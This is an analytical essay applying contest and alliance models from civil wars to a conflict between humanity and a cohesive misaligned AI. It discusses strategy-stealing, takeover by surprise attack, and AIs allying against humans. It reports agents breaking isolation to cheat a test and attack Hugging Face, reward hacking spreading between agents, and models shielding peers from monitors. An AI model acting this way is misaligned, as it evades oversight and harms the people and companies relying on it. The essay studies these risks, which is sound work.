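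The same event, such as a foreign invasion or a rise in the price of a mineral, can make two allies fight more at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether one is responding to the other. König and colleagues used rainfall to address this. Groups fight less in years when it rains more in their home areas, probably because farm work pays better and roads turn to mud. When it rains more in the home areas of a group's allies, any change in the group's own fighting is likely to be a response to the change in theirs, provided the calculation accounts for rain in the group's own area.

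The table shows how many more or fewer clashes a group takes part in when other groups take part in ten more.

| Ten more clashes by the group's | Simple regression | Using rainfall |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | no change | 1.1 fewer |
| Enemies | 0.7 more | 0.8 more |
| Neutral groups | not tested | no significant change |

These effects become large because a group's allies and enemies together fight far more than the group itself. The average group took part in six clashes a year. When its allies' total rose by one standard deviation, or 86 clashes, its own fell by about ten. When its enemies' total rose by one standard deviation, or 110 clashes, its own rose by about nine. The negative estimate for allies is notable because a clash in which two allies fight side by side counts for both, which should push the estimate up.

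The free-riding is limited because each group gained little from its allies' fighting. Under the sum rule, an ally's fighting would count as much as a group's own, and β would be 1. Here it is 0.11. If the average group and its 2.4 allies all fought equally hard, the allies would add only 27 per cent to its strength, compared with 240 per cent if they pooled their forces fully. This suggests that being on the same side helped these groups little in this war, although it does not directly measure coordination loss, because each group was fighting for its own share of the prize.

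König and colleagues then simulated the effects of different policies. Arms embargoes on selected groups generally failed, because other groups fought more when the targets fought less. Removing all foreign groups reduced violence by 27 per cent if alliances stayed the same, and by 41 per cent if the remaining groups could realign. Reconciling enemies could also work well. These results measure how much groups fought, not who won, and they count a skirmish the same as a major battle.

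### Movements with one dominant group

The political scientist Peter Krause argues that the balance of power within a movement matters more than the number of groups or the alliances between them. *The Structure of Success* (Krause, 2014) counts a group as significant if it has at least a third of the strongest group's members, wealth or seats in shared institutions. Krause calls a movement hegemonic if it has only one significant group.

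Krause's book *Rebel Power* (2017) extends the argument to 44 campaigns by the Algerian, Irish, Palestinian and Zionist movements over 140 years. The main results appear in his debate with reviewers, *Roundtable 10-16* (McAllister, Bakke and colleagues, 2018). Hegemonic movements won a state in 40 per cent of their campaigns. Other movements never won one, even when all their significant groups were allied. A third of allied movements did make some progress.

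In Krause's account, a dominant group can expect most of the benefits of victory and will suffer most if the government retaliates. Weaker groups have less to lose and may gain from a crackdown on their rivals. Leading groups restrained violence in 91 per cent of cases, while challengers escalated it in 52 per cent.

The National Liberation Front, or FLN, was the weakest significant group in Algeria when it began its revolt against France in 1954. France responded by dissolving a larger nationalist party, which had opposed the uprising. The FLN leader Ahmed Ben Bella later called this an "unspeakable relief". The FLN then spent years destroying or absorbing its competitors. In the first two years it killed 1,035 European civilians and 6,352 civilians from the Muslim population it claimed to be liberating.

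By 1958 Algeria's National Liberation Front (FLN) had no serious rival. President Charles de Gaulle looked for a more moderate Algerian "third force" to negotiate with and found none. When French settlers tried to provoke the FLN into breaking off peace talks in 1962, the FLN could hold back without worrying that a rival would call it weak. Algeria became independent that July.

McAllister and colleagues include several objections to this account. The political scientist Adria Lawrence points out that the FLN was losing militarily and that France left largely because of its own domestic politics. Some earlier Algerian groups did not clearly want independence, so their failure to get it shows little about the effect of division. In neighbouring Morocco, France removed the leaders of the main nationalist movement in 1952 and exiled the sultan in 1953. The movement fragmented, an insurgency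 broke out, and France brought back the sultan and granted independence. According to Lawrence, France did this because it wanted to concentrate on keeping Algeria.

Krause replies that the strength of the state cannot explain why the same movement did better in some periods than in others. This is a reasonable answer when the state's position stays the same, but France became less willing to make sacrifices to keep Algeria while the FLN was growing. The 44 campaigns are also less informative than their number suggests. They come from only four movements, and a movement rarely has to win independence more than once, so the sample can include only a handful of complete victories.

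Dominance can also harm the people a movement represents. Manara Magazine's *The Dilemma for Rebel Leaders* (2020) notes that the groups that dominated the Algerian and Eritrean movements at victory still ruled decades later. With no strong rivals, they could set rules that favored themselves.

### When division brings concessions

Some researchers have found advantages in division. Krause cites a 2011 study by Kathleen Gallagher Cunningham that found governments were more likely to make concessions to internally divided movements. A government may reward a moderate faction to isolate an extreme one, which gives the moderates something they might not have won alone.

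*Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* (2013), by the same researcher, found that divided movements were much more likely to be involved in civil wars, because it is harder for them to make credible promises or show what they would accept. The two findings are compatible because a government can satisfy one faction with a small concession and still face war with the others, much as an outsider in a contest can buy off one member of a coalition.

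Findley and Rudloff (2012), in *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars*, used a computer model to study what happens when fighting groups split. The modeled wars did not always last longer, and they often ended in negotiated agreements, possibly because a weakened faction will accept terms that the original group would have refused. But factions left out of an agreement may return to fighting, and Rudloff and Findley (2016) argue in *The downstream effects of combatant fragmentation on civil war recurrence* that splintering creates groups that could spoil a later peace.

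Governments have reasons both for and against dividing their opponents. If Krause is right, a movement with one dominant group will be less violent than a divided one but more likely to win. A government that wants to end a war also needs someone who can sign an agreement and make the other rebels keep it. Bakke and colleagues note that some states have encouraged links between rival groups for this reason.

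### Do movements lose because they split?

A movement may also split because it is losing. *One for All* studied armed groups from 1946 to 2008 and found that massive state violence against the civilians they claimed to represent made the groups more likely to fragment. A government powerful enough to inflict such violence may also be more likely to win, whether or not the rebels split.

Divided movements can win less often than united ones even if division has no effect on the outcome, because movements that face strong states may be both more likely to split and less likely to win. For example, say half of all movements face a strong state, and 70 per cent of these split and 10 per cent win, whether or not they split. The other half face a weak state, and 20 per cent of these split and 50 per cent win, again whether or not they split. United movements would then win 39 per cent of their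 wars and divided ones 19 per cent.

Peace talks can create the opposite bias. *Fueling Factionalism?* (Duursma and Fliervoet 2020) finds that negotiations make rebel groups more likely to split, because members disagree about whether to talk, what to sign and how to carry it out. Rebel groups will therefore split more often in wars that are already close to a settlement, which could make division look like a cause of peace.

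Researchers have dealt with parts of this problem. David Cunningham used monthly data on the parties to each war, which helps distinguish wars that began with many parties from those that gained them over time. Krause compared the same movement in different periods, which kept many features of the country and its people constant. Findley and Rudloff used simulations, in which the cause of a split is known but the results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

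The Congo study has the strongest design because it uses variation in rainfall, which armed groups can't control. However, it measures how groups respond to each other's fighting, not whether a united movement would have won. To answer that question, researchers would need something that splits some movements and not others without otherwise affecting their chances of winning, which rules out state violence and peace talks.

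### Syria

Hundreds of armed groups fought Syrian President Bashar al-Assad's government after the 2011 uprising. Foreign supporters urged them to unite, and Krause describes failed talks in Doha, Madrid and Istanbul. Foreign states also backed different groups, which gave those groups less reason to merge. In July 2013 the group that called itself Islamic State killed a commander of the Free Syrian Army, and by early 2014 it was at war with most of the other rebels.

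The government, with Russian and Iranian help, took advantage of these divisions. In Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, the two main rebel groups fought each other in 2016 while the army advanced into their territory. The next year Russia, Iran and Turkey agreed on four "de-escalation zones" where fighting was supposed to stop. In 2018 the government retook three of them: Eastern Ghouta in April, the area north of Homs in May and the south in July. This is a clear case of defeat in detail, since the truces freed troops for each attack.

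In Idlib, the remaining zone, the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham defeated or subdued its main rivals between 2017 and 2019. On 27 November 2024 it led an offensive with several allied groups. They took Aleppo within days and Hama on 5 December. Rebels in the south then rose again and reached Damascus, and Assad fled on 8 December.

Krause's theory fits Idlib, where a dominant group could train and plan without fear of local rivals. It fits Syria as a whole less well, because Assad's opponents were still divided when he fell. During the offensive that toppled him, Turkish-backed rebels were fighting Kurdish-led forces in the north. Assad's allies were also much weaker than before, since Russia was occupied in Ukraine and Israel had badly damaged the Lebanese group Hezbollah. Many Syrian soldiers did not fight. The offensive might have failed against the government of 2018, even if the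 rebels had been united.

### Myanmar

Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021 and soon faced both new resistance forces and decades-old ethnic armies. On 27 October 2023 three of the ethnic armies, known as the Three Brotherhood Alliance, attacked posts across northern Shan State, near the Chinese border. One of them, the Arakan Army, opened a second front in the western state of Rakhine in November, and other groups attacked elsewhere. The military could not reinforce every front and lost hundreds of posts and several towns.

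The largest ethnic army, the United Wa State Army, officially stayed neutral, but in January 2024 it received two towns that the alliance had captured. This is close to pure free-riding, although the Wa had also supplied weapons to alliance members.

In August 2024 another member of the alliance, the Kokang force MNDAA, announced that it had taken Lashio, where one of the army's regional commands was based. China, which wanted stability and trade on its border, closed crossings and pressured the group. The MNDAA accepted a ceasefire in January 2025 and returned Lashio to the army in April. The army then turned on the third member, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army, and retook the towns of Nawnghkio, Kyaukme and Hsipaw between July and October. That group signed a ceasefire at the end of October and agreed to give up two more towns.

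The Arakan Army had taken 14 of Rakhine State's 17 townships by the end of 2024, and it kept fighting. Myanmar's military held elections in stages from December 2025, but there was no voting in many areas outside its control. The party the military backed won.

The allies had done well without a single commander while they attacked together, but their gains in the north proved fragile once one member could make a separate peace and leave the next to face the army. Chinese pressure might have forced even a unified movement to stop, and the army had also begun conscripting soldiers and using more drones. But a unified movement could have refused any settlement that left the army free to attack another part of it.

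## How much coordination loss humanity could afford against a cohesive AI adversary

Myanmar's army made peace with one opponent and then attacked the next. A misaligned AI could try the same against a much larger coalition. Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that works about as well. If the assumption holds, humans with 99 per cent of the world's resources can expect about 99 per cent of the influence against an AI with 1 per cent. The influence must be flexible, meaning humans can decide later how to use it.

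The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about symmetric board games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player cannot have a winning strategy in such a game, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy. Competition between humans and an AI would not be such a game, so Christiano relies on a different result, by Jessica Taylor.

### Copying the adversary in equal blocs

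In Taylor's theorem, many players each choose an action and then receive shares that always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so only the actions matter and not who takes them. Suppose there are a thousand players, of whom the AI controls ten and humans control 990. The AI may choose its actions at random, but the humans know the probabilities it uses. The proof then takes five steps:

1. The humans divide into 99 blocs of ten players.
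2. Each bloc chooses its ten actions by the AI's method, independently of the other blocs.
3. There are now 100 teams of ten that all behave alike, so by symmetry each can expect the same share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so the AI can expect 1 per cent.
5. Humans can expect the other 99 per cent.

The blocs don't have to agree with one another, but the ten players inside each bloc must coordinate as well as the AI's ten do. If the AI sends all its players to one randomly chosen place, ten humans who each pick a place separately have not copied its strategy. If the world's resources were spread evenly, a bloc with 1 per cent of them would contain about 80 million people, roughly the population of Germany, who would have to act as a single decision-maker.

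A counterexample posted in reply shows that a majority cannot always secure its full proportional share. Five players each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays 1, and the smaller group divides the money equally. Two players form a coalition, with one choosing red and the other blue. If the other three all choose blue, the one player on red collects 4, and the pair gains 3. Even if the three see the pair's choices first, the best they can do is split two to one, which still loses them 0.5 to the pair.

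With the total scaled to 1, this means that 60 per cent of the players can get no more than half. The theorem also guarantees them only half, because three players can form only one full bloc of two, with one player left over. Likewise, humans with 66 per cent of the players against an AI with 34 per cent could count on only half. At 99 to 1, nobody is left over.

A side with less than half the players has no general guarantee. In another of Taylor's examples, players receive a share only if they choose the same action as most of the others, so a majority that secretly agrees on one of many possible actions takes almost everything. If an AI grew until it controlled most of the players, it might be able to do the same.

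Even at 99 to 1, the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It applies only to expected shares, so it allows a 1 per cent chance that the AI takes everything. It counts a win by any bloc as a win for humanity, even though the blocs copy a strategy that treats everyone else as a rival. It also assumes that humans can discover the AI's strategy and carry it out.

### Christiano's doubts and his critics

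Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail. One is that coordinating around simple goals may be easier than coordinating around complicated human values. Two AI systems that each want as many resources as possible could agree on a plan quickly, while two governments might still be arguing about their goals. He also mentions that people have to stay alive to decide what they want, and that an AI could threaten to destroy things humans value.

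In discussions of the essay, Christiano explains that he meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments. For example, someone might show that a certain AI design would lead to an acceptable outcome if the assumption held. Making the assumption true would then be a separate research goal. He also argues that humans would not need to work out the AI's strategies themselves. They could ask an aligned AI, one that does what they want, to gather influence for them, and it would know as much as an unaligned AI about which resources are useful.

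Delegating its strategy to one AI could also help a bloc coordinate, because the bloc would then have a single decision-maker. But its members would first have to agree on which AI to trust and what to tell it to do.

Some critics consider the assumption more or less false. They argue that humans and their aligned AIs would quarrel among themselves and obey laws and customs that an unaligned AI could ignore. An AI could also start a pandemic that harmed only humans, who would have no equivalent weapon. Taylor's symmetric game leaves out these differences.

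Other critics point out that real conflicts can destroy value, whereas the shares in Taylor's game always add up to 1. Suppose humans and an AI are equally strong, and each wins half the time if neither acts. Humans have the first chance to use a weapon that gives its user a 60 per cent chance of victory and otherwise destroys everything. If they don't use it, the AI gets the same chance, and it would use the weapon because it cares only about winning. Humans value victory at 3, living under the AI at 2 and destruction at 0. Using the weapon is therefore worth 1.8 to them, leaving it to the AI is worth 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2. They surrender, so the AI wins because it is more willing to risk destruction, even though it is no stronger.

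The two camps disagree less than they seem to. People who find the assumption useful mostly treat it as a starting point, then ask why it would fail in a given situation and by how much. Contest models give a rough answer for one cause of failure, coordination loss.

### The margin for coordination loss

Suppose humanity's combined strength is k times the adversary's, and division wastes a fraction L of it. Humanity can then use k(1 − L) times the adversary's strength. The two sides are equal when

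L = 1 − 1/k.

If humans are k times as strong as the AI, they can waste up to 1 − 1/k of their strength and still have an even chance in a symmetric contest. In Christiano's example k is 99, so humans could waste about 99 per cent of their strength. If they were only twice as strong as the AI, they could waste 50 per cent.

Few people would accept an even chance of losing control of the future. In the ratio form, a 90 per cent chance of winning takes nine times the adversary's strength at m = 1 and three times at m = 2. The affordable losses are then much smaller when k is low:

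| Humanity's strength relative to the AI's | For an even chance | For a 90% chance, m = 1 | For a 90% chance, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 times | 99% | 91% | 97% |
| 10 times | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 times | 50% | out of reach | out of reach |

At m = 1, humans need 99 times the AI's strength for a 99 per cent chance of winning. In Christiano's example, they would have that much only if they used all their resources perfectly.

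The margin also shrinks if the adversary grows faster than humanity does. The next table starts at 99 to 1 and shows the effect of repeatedly doubling the AI's strength relative to humanity's.

| Doublings | Humanity's strength relative to the AI's | Affordable loss for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99% |
| 2 | 25 | 96% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 84% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 68% |
| 6 | 1.5 | 35% |
| 7 | 0.8 | none |

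The margin stays large for most of this period, then disappears within about two doublings. A coalition that judged its safety by how much waste it could currently tolerate might therefore act too late.

Coordination loss also shortens the time before the AI matches humanity. The AI would have to double its resources 6.6 times to match a fully coordinated humanity, but only 3.3 times to match one that wasted 90 per cent of its strength. If each doubling took six months, the waste would cut the time from about 40 months to 20. Both times would be shorter if the AI grew by taking resources from humans. Against a fully coordinated humanity, its share would then have to double only 5.6 times, from 1 per cent to half.

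Humans might let this happen even if they could prevent it, for the same reason that the richer side in Hirshleifer's paradox of power puts a smaller share of its resources into fighting.

### Ninety-nine blocs against one AI

The table below applies models from earlier sections to 99 human blocs and one AI that has the same resources as a single bloc. The first three rows use the ratio form with m = 1 and assume that victory is a public prize, worth as much to each bloc as to the AI.

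| How the blocs fight | Humans' chance of winning | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully coordinated | 99% | One decision-maker directs all 99 |
| Free-riding, quadratic cost | 91% | Each bloc chooses its own effort |
| Free-riding, linear cost | 50% | Each bloc chooses its own effort, and none reaches the limit of its resources |
| All must hold | 37% | Each holds with a probability of 99%, independently, and one failure loses everything |
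| Met one at a time | Certain, unless the AI is about ten times as large | The square law applies, all forces are equally skilled, and no bloc helps another |

The odds of a human victory are 99 to 1 in the first row, √99 (about 9.9) to 1 in the second, and 1 to 1 in the third. The factor of ten in the last row comes from the square-root rule, which gives √99. An AI the size of one bloc would be destroyed along with the first bloc it fought.

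Each row isolates one problem under simple assumptions, and nobody knows which problem would matter most or whether several would occur together. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and it would be a mistake to average them or to treat 37 to 99 per cent as the range of likely outcomes.

Small changes in the assumptions can also change the results a great deal. Setting m = 2 raises the chance of winning in the second row from 91 to 99 per cent and leaves the third at 50. If the blocs had to divide a private prize, they would win 50 per cent of the time with quadratic costs and only 1 per cent with linear costs. If each bloc had a 99 per cent chance of holding for one year, the chance that all of them held for ten years would be about one in 20,000.

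The most doubtful assumption is that each bloc acts as a single party. Suppose every bloc split into 100 equal parties that chose their own effort, while the AI stayed unified. With a public prize and quadratic costs, the 9,900 human parties would have an effective size of √9,900, or 99.5, against the AI's 100. The humans' chance of winning would fall from 91 to 50 per cent, although they would still have 99 times the AI's resources.

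### Would many copies of an AI act as one?

The calculations so far treat the AI as perfectly cohesive, but an AI adversary would probably consist of many instances running at once. The most detailed evidence about how such instances behave comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) on computer-security tasks. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other.

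Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. They sent over 70,000 messages and files within a week, mostly about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, largely to learn how the test was scored.

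The agents showed little sign of free-riding. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes agents as often eager to take on parts of the shared projects. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, often after other agents had pressed them to. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board before the attack quickly joined the attack. The agents also developed a rough chain of command. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others.

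But willing members can still coordinate badly, as Sheremeta's weakest-link groups did. Wijk and colleagues describe duplicated work and conflicts between agents. During the period they studied, the agents did things a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but never found a general way to fool the scorer. The investigators found it hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them from their goal.

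This is mainly evidence about copies of one model. In a separate summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the primary model was an internal one, while a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. Many of the agents also shared a problem, because their tasks were impossible to complete honestly. They had less to lose by helping the group than a soldier or a government would.

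AI agents' motives for cooperating matter for predicting what they would do in a real conflict. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) note that an agent might help a copy because it cares about the group, or because the copy's success serves its own goals. Both kinds of agent behave alike until their interests diverge from the copy's, when only the first kind keeps cooperating. An adversary made up of the second kind could split as human coalitions do. Perrault and Wilder tested current models in a simulated economy where agents had to earn credits to pay for their own computing power. They found that different models cooperated for different reasons, and that framing the task differently could dramatically alter a model's behaviour.

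Tests of coordination itself give mixed results. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), teams of agents had to settle conflicts, mostly over who should pursue which goal, without discussing them. Five of the seven language models tested agreed on more than 90 per cent of the conflicts in the first round, but teams of the other two did worse than a simple method that used no language model. On the hardest version of the test in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), the best team of identical agents, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 17.5 per cent for coordination. Google has since released several stronger models.

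Adding agents can also create work. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes a study by Cemri and colleagues of seven systems that divide tasks among several agents. The gains over a single agent were often minimal. About 37 per cent of the failures came from problems between agents, such as lost information or conflicting assumptions, and about 42 per cent came from how people had specified and designed the systems. According to the review, coordination overhead grows with the number of agents and sometimes exceeds the benefit.

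Similarity does not always help AI agents coordinate. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) considers agents that share a limited resource and reason alike about its past use. They tend to use it at the same moment and overload it. Copies of an AI might likewise all attack the same target and leave others alone, unless something distinguished them from one another.

An adversary that wastes a fraction A of its own strength gives humans more room. The affordable loss becomes

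L = 1 − (1 − A)/k.

If the AI wasted half its strength, a humanity twice as strong as the AI could waste 75 per cent of its own strength instead of 50. A humanity 99 times as strong (k = 99) could waste 99.5 per cent instead of 99. The AI's cohesion therefore matters most when the two sides are close in strength.

### Would different AIs ally against humans?

A world with advanced AI might contain several misaligned systems from different developers, each with its own goals. Some people hope humans could play them off against each other. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that this would fail, mainly because the AIs could communicate with each other much faster and more precisely than with people.

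Ruthenis imagines a tribe that tries to set two rival colonial powers against each other. The colonisers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but between any two meetings with the tribe, they have many chances to compare notes and make each other better offers. Eventually they agree to divide the territory.

The AIs might also avoid the quarrels that trouble human allies. Ruthenis suggests that they could agree to build a successor whose goals combined theirs in fixed proportions, then give it all their resources. In the model of two allies against one outsider, replacing an expected quarrel between the allies with such an agreement raises their chance of winning from 20 to 50 per cent. Humans could not join the agreement if they had no way to check the successor's goals.

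However, Ruthenis accepts that the AIs could not build the successor while humans were still around. Until they built it, they could rely only on each other's promises, and each might fear that another would sabotage the project or grow strong enough to ignore it. Ruthenis expects them to cooperate anyway, since humans sometimes do so through treaties. The article also suggests that advanced AIs might reason so similarly that each could predict whether the others would keep a promise. No one can yet test this on the kind of systems Ruthenis has in mind.

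According to the first reply to the article, AIs would divide differently. Those partly aligned with human values would gather around humanity because they had something in common, and the misaligned ones would then have to form an opposing alliance. The reply compares this to the Second World War, in which the Allies shared more than the Axis powers did. But the Allies included the Soviet Union, so common values alone cannot explain that coalition.

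When one AI attacks, how the other AIs respond can matter more than how well humans coordinate. Suppose humans have half the world's resources and ten AIs have 5 per cent each. If one AI attacks and the other nine help the humans, the humans' side is 19 times as strong as the attacker, so it can waste about 95 per cent of its strength and still match the attacker. If the nine stay neutral, it can waste 90 per cent. If all ten AIs unite against the humans, the two sides are equal, and any waste leaves the humans weaker.

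### Whose side would humanity's own AIs take?

Much of humanity's strength in such a conflict might consist of AI systems that people already use. Systems that changed sides would do more damage than systems that stood aside, because they would also strengthen the adversary. Starting from k = 99, losing a tenth of humanity's strength would barely matter if that tenth stood aside. If it joined the AI, humanity's advantage would fall to about 8 to 1, and the coordination loss it could withstand would fall to 88 per cent. If half of humanity's strength changed sides, the AI would be slightly stronger.

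The agents in the July incident were OpenAI's own, running on computers it paid for. Anyone counting resources beforehand would have put them on the human side. The agents were trying to pass a test, not seize power, but they were using those resources in ways the company had forbidden.

Forbidden behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. When a shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent of agents cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

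In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Three rounds after cheating first spread, 30 per cent of agents were cheating if honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent if they posted warnings. Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

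Copying a shortcut is very different from joining a rebellion, and none of the agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. But the results suggest that the AIs on the human side would not decide independently. Both bad examples and warnings could spread among them. Using models from several developers might limit the damage if some resist influences that affect the others.

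Humans might also rely on AIs to watch other AIs. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) covers research led by Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, on models that protect other models. Song warned that oversight breaks down if a monitor won't report a peer's failures. Some critics replied that the models may have recognised the situation as artificial, so the results might reflect the experiment more than real cooperation among AIs.

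Loyal AIs might still be weaker than disloyal ones. A developer may make a system safer by having it act cautiously or wait for human approval. If this halved the usefulness of all the AIs on the human side, and those AIs made up most of humanity's strength, k would fall by nearly half. Christiano also worries that people will give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. The AI could then gain part of humanity's strength without fighting for it.

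### If one surprise move can decide

A comparison of resources means little if the AI can win with a single move. Some critics of the strategy-stealing assumption argue that current technology favours attackers so heavily that even a group with 0.25 per cent of the world's resources would have a good chance of defeating everyone else. Such a group could also stay hidden, leaving the others unaware that they had an opponent.

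A simple way to include this is to give the AI some chance of winning by surprise attack before the ordinary contest begins. If that chance were 30 per cent, fully coordinated blocs would win 69 per cent of the time (0.7 × 99 per cent), and blocs that free-ride with quadratic costs would win 64 per cent. Halving the chance of a successful surprise attack would raise the second figure to 77 per cent, a larger improvement than ending free-riding.

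Countries would need to do much of the work of preventing a surprise, such as sharing information about suspicious behaviour and protecting dangerous equipment, before anyone was sure there was an enemy. That is when each country has the least reason to contribute. Some of these tasks are also only as effective as the weakest country's effort. If the AI needs only one laboratory to make a pathogen, strict controls in 98 countries won't stop it from using a laboratory in the 99th.

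The AI would also have to keep its preparations secret. If it needed help from many other systems, any of them could expose it, like the agents in Vaid's networks that posted warnings. But the secrecy need not be permanent. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI has since described agents using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

An AI that understood its position would also choose when to fight. With 1 per cent of the resources and no prospect of surprise, it would do better to cooperate and wait. If it attacked, that would suggest it had found a weakness, grown much stronger or misjudged the odds. Humanity's margin when the AI attacked could therefore be much smaller than its average margin over time.

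### Treating humanity as one player

The best-known model of a conflict between humans and AI leaves out human division altogether. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) treat humanity and a misaligned AI as two players who each choose whether to attack or to leave the other alone. An attack means trying to destroy the other side or permanently take away its power. Their illustrative payoffs are:

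| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get from peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs basic legal rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, so that both sides gain more from peace.

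Humans can do worse if humanity is divided. Suppose 99 countries share humanity's payoff equally, but a country that attacks the AI loses 500 that the others don't share. A unified humanity would still attack. But if the AI is attacking, a country that fights back raises humanity's shared payoff from 0 to 1,000 and receives only about 10 of it. No country would fight back, because it would lose 500 to gain about 10. The AI still does better by attacking, so humans end up with 0 instead of 500.

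This assumes the payoff is private. If it consists mainly of survival, which every country enjoys in full, a country would gain 1,000 by fighting back and would be willing to give up 500 to do so if no other country fought back. The countries would then face a volunteer's dilemma.

Division also makes peace harder to keep. Suppose trade raises the value of peace to 4,000 for each side and lowers the gain from a one-sided attack to 3,500. Peace is now an equilibrium, but only if each side trusts the other enough. The AI does better to stay peaceful with a single world government as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below one third. If any of 99 countries could attack it, and each decided independently, the AI would do better to stay peaceful only if it thought each country's chance of attacking was below about 0.4 per cent.

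Legal rights raise the same difficulty, because a court in one country cannot protect an AI from another country's army. But an AI that distrusted some governments could still trade with others, and the countries that profited would have a reason to restrain the rest. This might prevent a war, but if one broke out, the AI's trading partners might stay out of it.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, neither side can negotiate before choosing. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* instead uses a bargaining model, in which war happens when two sides fail to reach a settlement both would prefer. Goldstein argues that such failures are especially likely between humans and an AI with broadly human abilities. Humans would struggle to measure the AI's abilities or understand how it worked, and the two sides might draw different conclusions from the same facts. Each would also have trouble making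 promises the other could believe.

A divided humanity would probably make these problems worse. The AI would have to estimate how many countries would fight as well as how strong they were, and the countries might not know this either. As in civil wars, a settlement that needed everyone's consent would also be harder to reach. The AI could avoid this by making separate deals, which might bring peace with some countries while leaving the others weaker.
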